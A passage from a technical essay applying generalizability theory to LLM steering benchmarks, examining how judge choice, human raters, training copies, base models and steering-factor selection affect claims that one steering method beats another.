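Pairwise judging also has an order bias. On average, a system's win rate was 8.6 percentage points higher when its reply came first than when it came second. The advantage varied between systems, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points and a maximum of 25, so showing every method first doesn't cancel the bias. A steering benchmark that uses pairwise judging needs to judge every pair in both orders.

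### What may carry over to steering

The formula for the ceiling holds for any crossed design, but the numbers come from general chat benchmarks, and the ceiling could be higher or lower in steering studies. Steering methods often differ widely in effect, from near zero for some added vectors to more than half the scale for prompting, which raises $\sigma^2_m$ and therefore the ceiling. Judges may also agree more easily on whether a reply mentions rental services than on its overall quality. But strong steering produces repetitive or broken text, and judges could differ in how harshly they score it, which could lower the ceiling.

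Each of the 14 models in Anand's study appeared under three prompt configurations, which are the part of the study closest to steering. The configurations accounted for 55.7% of the differences between systems on MT-Bench but none of the differences on the selected questions. Questions that separate models well may therefore be useless for separating ways of prompting one model, so a steering benchmark should test its questions on steering methods.

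In Anand's smaller checks, reaching the same model through another provider produced only 1.4% to 5.0% as much disagreement as switching to a different current model, so several copies of one model amount to one judge on a panel. Among five open-weight judges, those from different model families disagreed 2.17 times as much as those from the same family. Judges' preference for their own family explained less than 5% of the method-by-judge component.

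Repeated calls to one judge can't reveal that component, however consistent the answers are. Anand's judges looked perfectly consistent because the calls returned stored answers, which was discovered only because each response carried an identifier.

### Three judges for seven steering methods

The most direct evidence on steering comes from Jafari and colleagues, who had Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite score seven methods on AxBench's task. The table gives two indices of agreement between these judges for Gemma-2-2B, both of which equal 1 when agreement is perfect. If one judge is always stricter than another by the same amount, that difference lowers Krippendorff's alpha but doesn't affect this version of the intraclass correlation (ICC).

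| Method | Krippendorff's alpha | ICC |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| LoReFT | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Linear artificial tomography | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| DiffMean | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Steering prompt | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| Principal component analysis | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| DPO | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| All replies pooled | 0.81 | 0.81 |

Jafari and colleagues train MetaSteer with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies. The judges agreed least on this method. Jafari and colleagues suggest that DPO replies are harder to score because they express the concept more subtly.

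The pooled alpha of 0.81 is higher than that of every method except LoRA, and the seven separate values average only 0.65. Pooling raises agreement because it adds the differences between methods to the differences between replies. Suppose that within each method, real differences between replies have a variance of 0.10 and the judges' disagreement has the same variance. The ICC for any one method is then

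$$\frac{0.10}{0.10 + 0.10} = 0.50$$

If the method averages also differ, with a variance of 0.33, the pooled ICC is

$$\frac{0.10 + 0.33}{0.10 + 0.33 + 0.10} = 0.81$$

although the judges are no better at rating any particular reply. They mostly agree that fluent, on-target replies from a good method are better than failed replies from a bad one. By the same arithmetic, a low value for one method doesn't prove that the judges rated it badly. If nearly all DPO replies were good, they would differ little, and a normal amount of disagreement would give a low alpha.

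Comparing the two indices gives a hint about $\sigma^2_{mj}$, which neither measures. Alpha and the ICC are equal for DiffMean and far apart for the steering prompt and DPO. The judges therefore seem to differ in strictness on prompted and DPO replies but not on DiffMean's. Jafari and colleagues found that one judge was consistently more lenient, for example on those two methods, and they describe the differences as largely a matter of scale. But if a judge is more lenient towards some methods than others, the gaps between the methods' scores still change. This uneven leniency may arise because many DiffMean replies fail completely, so a lenient judge scores them as low as a strict one does.

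The method rankings stayed the same under all three judges, which is the most reassuring result in the analysis. This agreement is stronger evidence for large gaps between methods than for small ones. MetaSteer's lead over prompting on AxBench ranges from 0.06 points on Qwen3-4B to 0.65 on Llama-3.2-3B, and a judge's slight preference for one method could reverse only the smaller lead. The size of such preferences can't be determined from the variance decomposition because it omits the interaction between method and judge.

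### Agreement on methods, disagreement on replies

In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026) had two judges from different companies rate nine methods. They steered a model's answers to climate questions towards one of four values, such as social justice, by adding a vector. They computed the vectors in four ways, each with and without a correction for overlap between the values. The *net steering effect* is the rate at which a judge picks the steered reply over the unsteered one for its emphasis on the target value, minus the same rate for the other three values. The table gives this effect in percentage points.

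| Source of the vector | DeepSeek, plain | DeepSeek, corrected | GPT-4o, plain | GPT-4o, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 1.5 | 3.8 | 8.1 | 5.6 |
| Difference in means | 4.0 | 15.3 | 3.8 | 15.4 |
| One contrasting pair | −1.7 | 4.0 | 3.7 | 5.8 |
| Principal component | 5.3 | 6.8 | 5.4 | 7.9 |

(The ninth method, which steers each value at a different layer, scored 2.8 and 0.8.)

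DeepSeek and GPT-4o give almost identical scores to the paper's main method, the corrected difference in means, and to the plain versions of the difference in means and the principal component. Their scores for the other six methods differ by one to seven points. The plain linear probe ranks eighth of nine under DeepSeek and second under GPT-4o, and the correction helps it under only one of the two judges.

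A small G-study of these averages shows that the agreement depends largely on one method. With all nine methods, the method component is 15.4 and the interaction with the judge is 3.7, so the coefficient for one judge is 0.81. Without the corrected difference in means, the components are 2.0 and 4.1, and the coefficient drops to 0.33. The interaction includes some random variation in individual judgments, so the true upper limits on the coefficients are somewhat higher. Even so, the data support the claim that one method stands out but provide little evidence about the order of the other eight.

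Verdicts on single comparisons were far less stable than the averages. DeepSeek and GPT-4o gave the same verdict (steered, unsteered or tie) on 59.2% of 7,200 comparisons. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.39, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Such disagreements add to the residual and average out over hundreds of comparisons, unless they tend to favour one method. They didn't seem to in the main comparison, where the correction's gain on the same replies was 8.1 points under DeepSeek and 9.5 under Llama-3.1-8B, although the two judges' kappa was only 0.35.

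The wording of the judge instruction mattered about as much as the choice of judge. Pan and colleagues asked DeepSeek in three ways about each of 50 pairs of corrected and plain replies.

| The judge had to pick the reply that | Corrected reply chosen |
|---|---|
| places more emphasis on the value | 40% |
| expresses the value more strongly | 48% |
| prioritizes the value more | 66% |

Any two wordings led to the same choice for only 46% to 60% of the pairs. Pan and colleagues balanced the sample to include pairs that favored each method, so the percentages don't show which method is better. But the swing from 40% to 66% shows that the choice of wording can decide a close comparison. It also raises the earlier question of exchangeability, because a reply can emphasize fairness throughout and still prioritize cost. A designer would have to decide whether "emphasizes" and "prioritizes" are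 two wordings of one question or two different questions.

### Human raters as another facet

Researchers usually check an LLM judge against people, but people also differ in strictness and can favor one method. In AxBench's check with five human raters, the raters had a correlation of 0.57 with one another and 0.58 with the judge, GPT-4o mini. If both figures compare single raters, the judge agreed with a person about as well as another person did. That isn't a high standard, because with a correlation of 0.57 between two people, a judge that reproduced the average opinion of all possible raters would have a correlation of about $\sqrt{0.57} = 0.75$ with any one of them.

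Anand's comparison on SummEval, a set of news summaries with human ratings, suggests that people differ more than LLM judges in which systems they favor. The system-by-rater variance, as a fraction of the true variance between 16 summarization systems, was 0.07 to 0.13 for LLM judges, 0.34 for experts and 0.67 for crowd workers. These ratios limit the reliability of a single rater to about 0.88 to 0.93 for LLM judges, 0.75 for experts and 0.60 for crowd workers. Replacing an LLM judge with one person could therefore make a comparison between systems less reliable.

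Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of these human checks on steering in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*. They drew 1,200 replies from experiments with prompting, fine-tuning and three activation-based methods, divided them evenly among themselves, and rated them without knowing which method had produced each one. Their judge was the open model OLMo2-32B, and the scale was AxBench's 0 to 2.

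| Rating | Weighted kappa | Same rating | One point apart | Two points apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | 0.78 | 992 | 141 | 55 |
| Instruction | 0.46 | 817 | 326 | 45 |
| Fluency | 0.62 | 1,004 | 169 | 15 |

Much of the disagreement about the instruction rating comes from 176 cases in which the person gave a 1 and the judge gave a 2. In many of these, the request was something like "Explain a belief", and the reply defined what a belief is without explaining one. If one steering method produced such replies more often than another, the judge's higher ratings would favor that method. Macocco and colleagues report agreement only for all methods combined, so their table doesn't show whether this happened.

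The design also makes it hard to measure the effect of human raters. Nearly every reply had only one, so that person's strictness can't be separated from everyone's uncertainty about the reply. Only 30 further replies went to all the raters. The average kappa on those was high, at 0.82, but the raters were co-authors who had presumably discussed what the ratings meant. A better design would have each person rate replies from every method to the same test prompts, and have several people rate a good share of the replies.

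Jafari and colleagues compared GPT-4o mini with one postgraduate student on 50 replies and found an ICC of about 0.70. In one of their examples, which shows how small differences in rating add up, the concept was scientific terms about research findings and the request was about drawers for clothes. The ratings are in the order concept, instruction, fluency.

| | GPT-4o mini | Harmonic mean | Student | Harmonic mean |
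|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering prompt | 1, 1, 1 | 1.0 | 1, 1, 2 | 1.2 |
| DPO | 2, 2, 2 | 2.0 | 2, 1, 2 | 1.5 |

GPT-4o mini and the student never differ by more than a point on any rating, and they agree on both concept ratings. But DPO leads by 1.0 in GPT-4o mini's ratings and by 0.3 in the student's. One pair of replies isn't enough to compare the methods, and a check of 50 replies with one person is too small to show whether this difference between the raters is a pattern.

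Pan and colleagues had people repeat 240 of their comparisons. The human results also favored the correction, though apparently for a different reason. In the main experiment, DeepSeek chose the corrected and plain replies about equally often for the target value (56.8% and 55.2%). The correction's advantage came from the other values, for which DeepSeek chose the corrected replies less often (42.9% against 49.4%). People chose the corrected replies far more often for the target value (33% against 15%) and slightly more often for the others (14% against 12%). Pan and colleagues interpret this as the same pattern. The human and DeepSeek percentages aren't directly comparable, because only DeepSeek's count ties as half a win, but the human data don't clearly support the claim that the correction reduces spillover.

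### When judges agree and are wrong

A larger panel of LLM judges makes a score more reliable but doesn't necessarily bring it closer to what people think, because the universe score includes any preference that all the judges share. When Anand went from one judge and 10 articles to nine judges and 50 articles on SummEval, the generalizability coefficient rose from 0.71 to 0.96, but the rank correlation with the experts' consensus rose only from 0.60 to 0.71. The panel's top three systems matched the experts' top three only 23% to 32% of the time, compared with 19% by chance, and adding judges didn't improve this.

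Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, looked for such shared preferences among 42 LLM judges, 27 of them retrained or otherwise adapted versions of other models. The judges rated answers in Indian languages about health, finance and daily life. Five of the judges and three people per answer rated the same 1,182 answers, which allows a direct comparison of average correlations.

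| Rating | Two judges | A judge and a person | Two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meets the requirements of the task | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| Hallucinations | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.36 |

On the last two ratings, LLM judges agree with each other as much as people agree with each other, but the judges agree much less with people. The judges must share some standard that people don't use. The gap is smaller for the task rating, which Mukherjee and colleagues describe as the only one with a verifiable answer.

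They also warn against comparing a judge with the average of several people while comparing people only with one another. An average contains less noise, so it is easier to match. On the task rating, the judges' correlation rises from 0.42 to 0.52 when the target is the average of all three people, which makes the judges appear to beat the human figure of 0.47. Pan and colleagues' check has the same problem. Their judge had a kappa of 0.51 with the human raters' majority vote, while the raters had 0.41 among themselves, but this doesn't show that the judge is closer to people than they are to each other.

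Mukherjee and colleagues tested whether a bigger panel would help by comparing averages of up to five judges with the average of two people. They also compared the third person with that average. They report the results as angles, whose cosines are correlations.

| Rating | One judge | Five judges | Unlimited judges (extrapolated) | The third person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meets the requirements of the task | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
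| Linguistic acceptability | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Hallucinations | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.44 |

On the task rating, two LLM judges were better than one human rater. On the other two ratings, even an unlimited number of similar judges would do worse than one human rater, but the gap for hallucinations is too small to take seriously because it is extrapolated from five judges.

Steering ratings probably fall on both sides of this divide. Whether a reply contains C++ syntax is easy to verify, and the judges agreed well with people on concept ratings in both SteerEval and Macocco and colleagues' study. Fluency and broad personality concepts leave more room for a standard that only LLMs share. A judge's agreement with a simpler measure does little to show that it rates replies as people would. Macocco and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.97 between their judge's concept scores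 and a measure of how close a reply's meaning is to the concept's name, across 48 combinations of model and method, but both can give a high score to a reply that repeats "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot".

The most useful check is to see whether people find the same gap between two methods as the judge does. Macocco and colleagues' counts allow a rough estimate of how many human ratings this takes. On the concept rating, the average squared difference between person and judge was $(141 + 4 \times 55)/1188 \approx 0.30$. With 200 replies from each method, the standard error for the difference between the human gap and the judge's gap is about

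$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.30}{200}} \approx 0.055$$

Human ratings would usually reveal a judge's bias toward one method if it exceeded about 0.11 points, provided that several people share the rating and each rates both methods. This is precise enough to confirm a lead of 0.3 points, but confirming a lead of 0.05 would take about 5,000 human-rated replies per method to reduce the standard error to 0.011.

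## Measuring the effect of training data, steering factor and base model

Even when human raters confirm that one method's replies are better, those replies usually come from a single trained copy of the method. The copy depends on one set of training examples and one random seed, and the researchers applied it at one layer of one base model. Another team using the same procedure would train a different copy and might get a different score. Each of these choices is a facet with only one condition, so its effect can't be estimated from the benchmark's data.

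### How luck in training looks like merit

Let $t$ stand for a trained copy. Copies are nested in methods, because a copy of DiffMean can't also be a copy of LoRA. Leaving out test prompts and judges, the score of copy $t$ of method $m$ on concept $c$ is

$$X_{mtc} = \mu + \nu_m + \nu_{t:m} + \nu_c + \nu_{mc} + \nu_{tc:m,e}$$

The effect $\nu_{t:m}$ is how far this copy scores above the method's average copy across all concepts. With one copy per method, every method average contains $\nu_m + \nu_{t:m}$, and the data cannot separate the two. The method component is then an estimate of $\sigma^2_m + \sigma^2_{t:m}$.

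Suppose the benchmark has 100 concepts and the true variance components are 0.040 for methods, 0.010 for copies, 0.060 for the method-by-concept interaction and 0.040 for the residual.

| | One copy, as reported | One copy, in reality | Three copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method component | 0.050 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Relative error variance | 0.0010 | 0.0110 | 0.0041 |
| Eρ² | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Minimum detectable difference | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.18 |

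More concepts wouldn't help, because the copy component is divided only by the number of copies. To estimate it, the investigator trains at least two copies of each method and tests them all on the same concepts, a design written (t:m) × c. The estimators are

$$\begin{aligned}
\hat\sigma^2_{tc:m,e} &= MS_{res} \\
\hat\sigma^2_{t:m} &= (MS_{t:m} - MS_{res})/n_c \\
\hat\sigma^2_{mc} &= (MS_{mc} - MS_{res})/n_t \\
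\hat\sigma^2_m &= (MS_m - MS_{t:m} - MS_{mc} + MS_{res})/(n_t n_c)
\end{aligned}$$

and the relative error variance becomes

$$\sigma^2(\delta) = \frac{\sigma^2_{t:m}}{n_t} + \frac{\sigma^2_{mc}}{n_c} + \frac{\sigma^2_{tc:m,e}}{n_t n_c}$$

Luck in training substantially changes a method's average score only when it affects many concepts at once. DiffMean computes a separate vector for each concept, so an unlucky sample of examples for "rental services" lowers one of 500 scores and has little effect on the average. In AxBench, Wu and colleagues used the same negative training examples for every concept and tuned each method's learning rate once, so these choices affect all the concepts together. Some newer methods train a single network for all concepts, so one unlucky training run could lower all of their scores.

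### What SteerScope found about training data

Yang and colleagues varied the training data on purpose. SteerScope has 144 training examples per concept, half of which express it. *Sample efficiency* is the percentage of a method's full gain that remains when it gets only $n$ of those examples:

$$\text{Eff}_m(n) = 100 \times \frac{\Delta_m(n)}{\Delta_m(144)}, \qquad n = 6, 12, 36, 72$$

Here $\Delta$ is the gain in harmonic-mean score over the unsteered model, averaged over 50 concepts with ten test prompts each. On Gemma-2-9B, DiffMean and HyperSteer kept a relatively large part of their gain with a few examples, while A-PSR, LoRA, ReFT-r1 and FLAS needed more examples. HyperSteer is a network that turns a description of any concept into a steering vector. FLAS, the method from *Beyond Steering Vector*, moves the activations in several small steps, which one network computes for all concepts.

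These curves are hard to interpret in detail because each training-set size has only one draw of examples, and the steering factor stays at the value that worked best with all 144 examples. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (2025) found that larger training sets allow stronger steering, so a vector built from six examples may have needed a lower factor than the one used.

*Sample sensitivity* measures the luck of the draw. Yang and colleagues trained five copies of each method, each on a different draw of 24 examples per concept, and tested them all on the same 20 prompts per concept. They kept the initialization seed and the steering factor constant, and had the model always choose the most probable next token. For each concept they took the standard deviation of the five gains, then averaged these over the concepts:

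$$S_m = \frac{1}{n_c}\sum_c \sqrt{\frac{1}{4}\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(\Delta_{mcs} - \bar\Delta_{mc}\right)^2}$$

The table gives results for Gemma-2-2B. The last column comes from the English part of the language test, which used different prompts and random sampling.

| | Gain with 24 examples | Sensitivity | Gain with 144 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering prompt | 0.79 | 0.00 | 0.84 |
| A-PSR | 0.63 | 0.12 | 0.95 |
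| LoReFT | 0.53 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| LoRA | 0.39 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| HyperSteer | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.58 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.45 |
| FLAS | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| DiffMean | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| Random direction | −0.02 | 0.03 | −0.01 |

The size of the training set can change which method scores higher. A-PSR and LoReFT score above the steering prompt with 144 training examples but well below it with 24.

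The random direction is a control, computed by applying DiffMean after shuffling the labels. It has nothing to do with the concept, so its sensitivity of 0.03 shows how much scores vary when there is no real effect. DiffMean's sensitivity is barely higher, but with 24 examples it had almost no effect that could vary, so its low sensitivity isn't evidence that it is robust.

The measured effect of training data is zero for prompting by construction, because all five runs used the same steering prompt. The equivalent of drawing new training examples would be writing a new steering prompt, which this test didn't include.

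For the other methods, sensitivity probably overstates the effect of the training examples, because a slightly different vector can change a whole reply even without random sampling. In *Beyond Steering Vector*, replies for the same concept had a standard deviation of about 0.43, so the average of 20 independent replies would have a standard deviation of $0.43/\sqrt{20} \approx 0.10$. Chance variation among the five copies is smaller because they answered the same prompts, but it could still account for much of A-PSR's 0.12.

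In the score model, $S_m^2$ is roughly $\sigma^2_{t:m} + \sigma^2_{tc:m,e}$, and averaging over concepts shrinks only the second term. If a copy of A-PSR scores high or low independently on each concept, its average over 50 concepts has a standard deviation across copies of only $0.12/\sqrt{50} \approx 0.02$. If it scores high or low on all concepts alike, the standard deviation is 0.12. Yang and colleagues could separate these cases with the scores they already have, by averaging each copy's scores over concepts and then taking the standard deviation across the five copies. Their published confidence intervals come from resampling only the concepts and, as they point out, leave out uncertainty from the training seed.

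The number of training concepts also matters, at least for FLAS. In *Beyond Steering Vector*, FLAS beats prompting on Gemma-2-2B, 1.02 to 0.76, after training on about 16,000 concepts. When Yang and colleagues trained it on 500, prompting had the larger gain. The results seem compatible, because *Beyond Steering Vector* reports that FLAS overtakes prompting only between 1,900 and 5,500 training concepts.

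### Format, selection and separate training runs

In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), Braun compares seven training-prompt formats and concludes that better training data can't fix unreliable steering. Each format had 250 training samples per dataset and shifted between 29% and 43% of the test samples in the wrong direction. This is good evidence that the format matters little, but weaker evidence about which examples to use, because the comparison varied the format instead.

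*Genesis Steering* (2026) tested ten random subsets of 256 examples on Tülu-3-8B and found almost the same steerability for each, between 0.949 and 0.981. Examples that the model had probably seen in training did better than the random subsets. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which hadn't been trained on that data, the same selected examples did worse than random ones by 0.06 to 0.45.

Little is known about how much separate training runs differ, but the variants of FLAS allow a rough estimate. *Beyond Steering Vector* trained each variant once. Moving the intervention from layer 20 to layer 15 lowered the score from 1.015 to 0.946, which the paper reports as significant at the 1% level. That test accounts only for the choice of concepts, so it can't rule out that the drop came from differences between training runs. The standard version and five variants with extra steps or a larger network all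 scored between 0.981 and 1.020, with a standard deviation of 0.014. If these six were copies of one method, the difference between two copies would have a standard deviation of about 0.02. The drop of 0.069 is more than three times that, so layer 15 is probably worse.

### Does the result hold on another base model?

AxBench's published averages allow a small G-study with the base model as a facet. It covers the 11 methods that Wu and colleagues tested on both sizes of Gemma-2, with scores averaged over two layers. The variance component is 0.088 for methods and 0.0064 for their interaction with the base model, so Eρ² for one base model is 0.93. The minimum detectable difference between two methods is about 0.25 points.

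Prompting accounts for 84% of that interaction. It scores 0.003 points higher than LoReFT on the 2B model and 0.303 points higher on the 9B model, so testing only the 2B model would have shown almost no difference between them.

The effect of the layer also depends on the method. On the 2B model, DiffMean averages 0.297 at layer 10 and 0.178 at layer 20, while prompting doesn't depend on a layer. Yang and colleagues intervened at layer 20 for every single-layer method because the developers of HyperSteer, FLAS and S-PSR (the one-layer version of A-PSR) had used it. That probably put DiffMean at a disadvantage on the smaller model. Layer 20 is also at a different relative depth in each model, 77% of the way through the 2B model and 48% of the way through the 9B model.

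Results from two sizes of one model family are weak evidence about language models in general. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman et al., 2025) tested three methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The original papers had used only a few models.

DoLa is meant to make answers more factual. It compares each possible next token's probability at the last layer with its probability at an earlier layer, and favors tokens whose probability has risen. Its inventors reported results only for the first Llama family. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, DoLa raised the accuracy of Llama 7B from 26% to 32% and that of Pythia 6.9B from 23% to 26%. None of the other eight models improved, and three got worse by two to five percentage points. The average change over all ten was −0.1 points. Da Silva and colleagues reported the best settings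 for each model, chosen by the same accuracy score, which should have biased the results in DoLa's favor.

The other two methods, function vectors and task vectors, condense worked examples of a task (such as pairs of opposites) into a vector, so the model can do the task without seeing them. A task vector is the model's activation at one layer after reading the examples, and it replaces the activation in a new prompt. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads, which are small components within the layers. The table shows how often, across all combinations of model and task, each vector recovered a given fraction of the accuracy the same model reached with five worked examples in its prompt.

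| | At least 50% | At least 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 47% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vectors, best settings | 76% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vectors, best layer | 69% | 35% | 16% |

The scores in the "best settings" row are inflated. The search covered eight numbers of attention heads, eight strengths and every layer, which is about 2,000 combinations for a model with 32 layers. Da Silva and colleagues took the highest score on 50 test pairs, apparently without using separate pairs for the search. Even so, almost half of the combinations stayed below 90%.

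The differences between models also depended on the method. Models with additional training after pretraining did better with function vectors but worse with task vectors. Da Silva and colleagues compared the number of layers, vocabulary size and other architectural features, and found no clear pattern that explained the failures.

Nobody appears to have repeated the study, and none of its methods is meant to introduce a concept into free text, so it can't show whether DiffMean or LoRA transfers. Later work on added vectors is more encouraging, provided that each model gets its own settings. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) switched replies between English and Chinese in four model families, but the best layers differed widely. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found that the usual advice to steer at the middle layer failed on both models it tested. In Gemma-2-2B, a vector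 added at layer 22 made the model place Big Ben in Paris, but had no effect at layer 13. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) took strengths of 3 to 4 for Mistral-7B and 20 to 23 for Falcon-7B from earlier work.

Disagreement about the best setting isn't meaningful when many settings work about equally well, because chance then determines which one scores highest. *SteeringSafety* (2025) reports little agreement between methods on the best layer. In one of its tests on Qwen2.5-3B, the layers chosen for five methods ranged from 11 to 25, but the methods' validation scores ranged only from 0.835 to 0.864.

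### Choosing the steering factor

The steering factor has the same problem, and researchers choose it in almost every study of activation-based methods. Suppose 14 factors are equally good, each with a true average score of 1.0, and single replies vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.4. The average of five replies then has a standard error of 0.18. The highest of 14 such averages will be about 1.7 standard errors above the true average, so the winning factor will appear to score 1.3. Prompting has no factor to choose, so its score isn't inflated in this way.

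Fresh test prompts, like AxBench's second set of five, remove the bonus. The choice of steering factor is still noisy, which tends to lower the scores of methods that use one. If one factor is truly 0.2 points better than another, someone comparing them on five replies each would choose the worse one about 21% of the time. With 20 replies each, this falls to 6%.

Jørgensen and Hansen get more out of their replies with repeated cross-validation. They generated 20 replies at each strength, chose the strength on three quarters of the prompts and scored it on the rest, then rotated the quarters and repeated the procedure ten times with new splits. Every prompt helps with both tasks, but never in the same round. (They present the separate choice for each concept as a departure from AxBench, but Wu and colleagues did that too.)

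For each method, Yang and colleagues instead chose the single steering factor with the highest average score on their whole English evaluation set. They acknowledge that this makes the scores somewhat optimistic.

| | AxBench | SteerScope |
|---|---|---|
| One factor for | Each method and concept | Each method |
| Replies behind each candidate | 5 | About 5,000 |
| Selection replies count in the score | No | Yes |
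| Bonus from chance | None | About 0.01 at most |
| Main cost to the method | Often misses the best factor | The same strength for every concept |
| Judge for both steps | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o mini |

Reusing the evaluation set hardly matters with 5,000 replies per factor. More importantly, the two benchmarks measure different things. AxBench estimates how well a method works when tuned for each concept, and SteerScope estimates how well it works at one general setting. *Beyond Steering Vector*, which uses a fixed strength, argues that tuning each concept separately can hide how sensitive a method is to its factor. This is a fair objection, since a high score at the best factor doesn't show whether a slightly higher factor would ruin the reply. A benchmark could report both scores, and the gap between them would show how much a method depends on tuning.

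Neither procedure protects against the judge's own preferences. Suppose a method should score 1.2 at factor 1.0 and 1.0 at factor 1.4, but the judge overrates the heavy-handed replies at factor 1.4 by 0.3 points. The search picks factor 1.4, and the judge gives the method 1.3 on fresh prompts as well. That score is 0.3 points too high, and the chosen factor is worse for users than 1.0. Choosing the factor with one judge and scoring with another would solve this, unless both judges share the preference.

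*Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) selects even more freely, keeping the highest score across steering strengths for each question. If each of five strengths succeeded 30% of the time independently, this rule would report 83%. The result is a reasonable upper limit because it shows whether any strength works, but users can't know in advance which one will. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) tunes its settings on three concepts that partly overlap the 500 test concepts. The overlap is too small to matter much, and tuning on only three concepts is the bigger weakness.

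Researchers also choose which steering factors to try, and a method whose best factor is not among them will look weaker than it is. For AxBench-style tests, *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) tried 14 factors from 0.4 to 100, while SteerScope used 14 factors from 0.2 to 5 for 11 of its 23 methods.

### What counts as part of the method

Tuning counts as part of the method if a user could do the same tuning with the same data and budget before seeing the test results. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) describes the choice of strength as still largely heuristic and proposes a rule. The user first finds the largest strength at which the text doesn't break down, then searches below it for the strength that expresses the concept most while keeping the loss of quality within a set limit. A benchmark can test DiffMean with this rule as a single method, which is more complete than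 DiffMean alone.

The budget should be similar for every method, and AxBench's 70 search replies per concept would be enough to try 14 steering prompts on five requests each.

| Choice | How to treat it |
|---|---|
| Which training examples, which seed | Random facet, because the next user will have others |
| Number of training examples | Fixed, and stated in the claim |
| Layer, learning rate, steering factor | Part of the method if its recipe includes the search; otherwise a facet to vary |
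| Best of several trained copies | Part of the method, at the cost of training them all |
| Base model | Fixed with two or three models; random only with many families |

If a method includes a search, each new copy has to repeat the whole search. The investigator draws new training examples, changes the seed, trains the method and chooses the layer and factor again. For prompting, a new copy is a newly written steering prompt. Testing five methods with three copies each on 30 concepts, with four test prompts per concept, would need 1,800 replies, plus those used for tuning. The variance component for copies would then have ten degrees of freedom, enough for a rough estimate.

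## Checking a published claim that one steering method is better

Most readers of a steering paper won't train three copies of anything. They have a results table and a sentence saying that one method beats another. An audit of that sentence needs little more than the paper itself:

1. Write down the object of measurement and the universe the sentence claims. "DiffMean beats PCA" compares two methods. "Prompting beats activation steering" compares two classes of method, so the methods within each class become a facet as well.
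2. List the facets and count the conditions of each. Those with a single condition are often mentioned only in an appendix.
3. Find out which facets the reported interval covers.
4. Mark the components that the design can't estimate, because they are mixed into the gap between the methods.
5. Compare the gap with a plausible minimum detectable difference, borrowing components from similar studies if necessary.
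6. Name the cheapest extra data that could change the verdict.

### Prompting against activation steering in AxBench

Wu and colleagues claim that prompting outperforms "all existing methods". This claim is narrower than the usual paraphrase that prompting beats activation steering. These are their average scores, on a scale of 0 to 2.

| | Average | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 |
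|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering prompt | 0.894 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 0.698 | 0.731 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | 0.777 | 0.764 | 0.701 | 0.722 |
| Full fine-tuning (20 concepts) | 0.676 | – | – | 0.637 | 0.714 |
| LoRA | 0.615 | 0.602 | 0.580 | 0.637 | 0.641 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.630 | 0.401 | 0.633 | 0.509 |
| DiffMean | 0.239 | 0.322 | 0.158 | 0.297 | 0.178 |
| SAE, feature chosen by description | 0.165 | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.177 | 0.151 |
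| SAE, feature chosen by detection accuracy | 0.157 | 0.186 | 0.143 | 0.166 | 0.132 |
| Linear artificial tomography | 0.127 | 0.127 | 0.134 | 0.117 | 0.130 |
| Principal component analysis | 0.105 | 0.128 | 0.104 | 0.107 | 0.083 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.108 | 0.099 | 0.095 | 0.091 |
| Supervised steering vector | 0.026 | 0.024 | 0.008 | 0.072 | 0.001 |

AxBench has plenty of concepts but only one LLM judge, one steering prompt per concept, one trained copy of each method and two base models from one family. The table gives no uncertainty intervals, and the design doesn't allow us to estimate the variance components for judges, steering prompts or trained copies.

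Prompting leads ReFT-r1, the best of the eight activation-based methods, by 0.351. The method-by-model component calculated earlier from these scores was 0.0064, and the average covers two models. If we borrow the invented value of 0.010 for the method-by-judge component, the minimum detectable difference is

$$1.96\sqrt{2\left(\frac{0.0064}{2} + 0.010\right)} \approx 0.32$$

The gap is just above this threshold, but part of it comes from averaging over layers. Someone using ReFT-r1 would choose layer 10 on the 2B model and layer 20 on the 9B model. In those two settings, prompting averages 0.887 and ReFT-r1 averages 0.632, so the gap shrinks to 0.255.

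Prompting's lead over DiffMean, 0.655, is twice the threshold. A judge's preference is unlikely to explain a gap that size, especially since the three judges in the MetaSteer study agreed on how the methods ranked. AxBench therefore shows that prompting beats DiffMean and the methods below it on this kind of concept. It also gives good evidence that prompting beats ReFT-r1 on the 9B model. On the 2B model at layer 10, prompting leads ReFT-r1 by 0.065, and a second judge could reverse the order.

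### How independent is SteerScope?

In SteerScope's comparison of 23 methods, Yang and colleagues found no activation-based method that produced both more of the concept and fewer side effects than the steering prompt. The comparison shares much of its design with the study it appears to replicate, so it is not a fully independent check.

| | AxBench | SteerScope |
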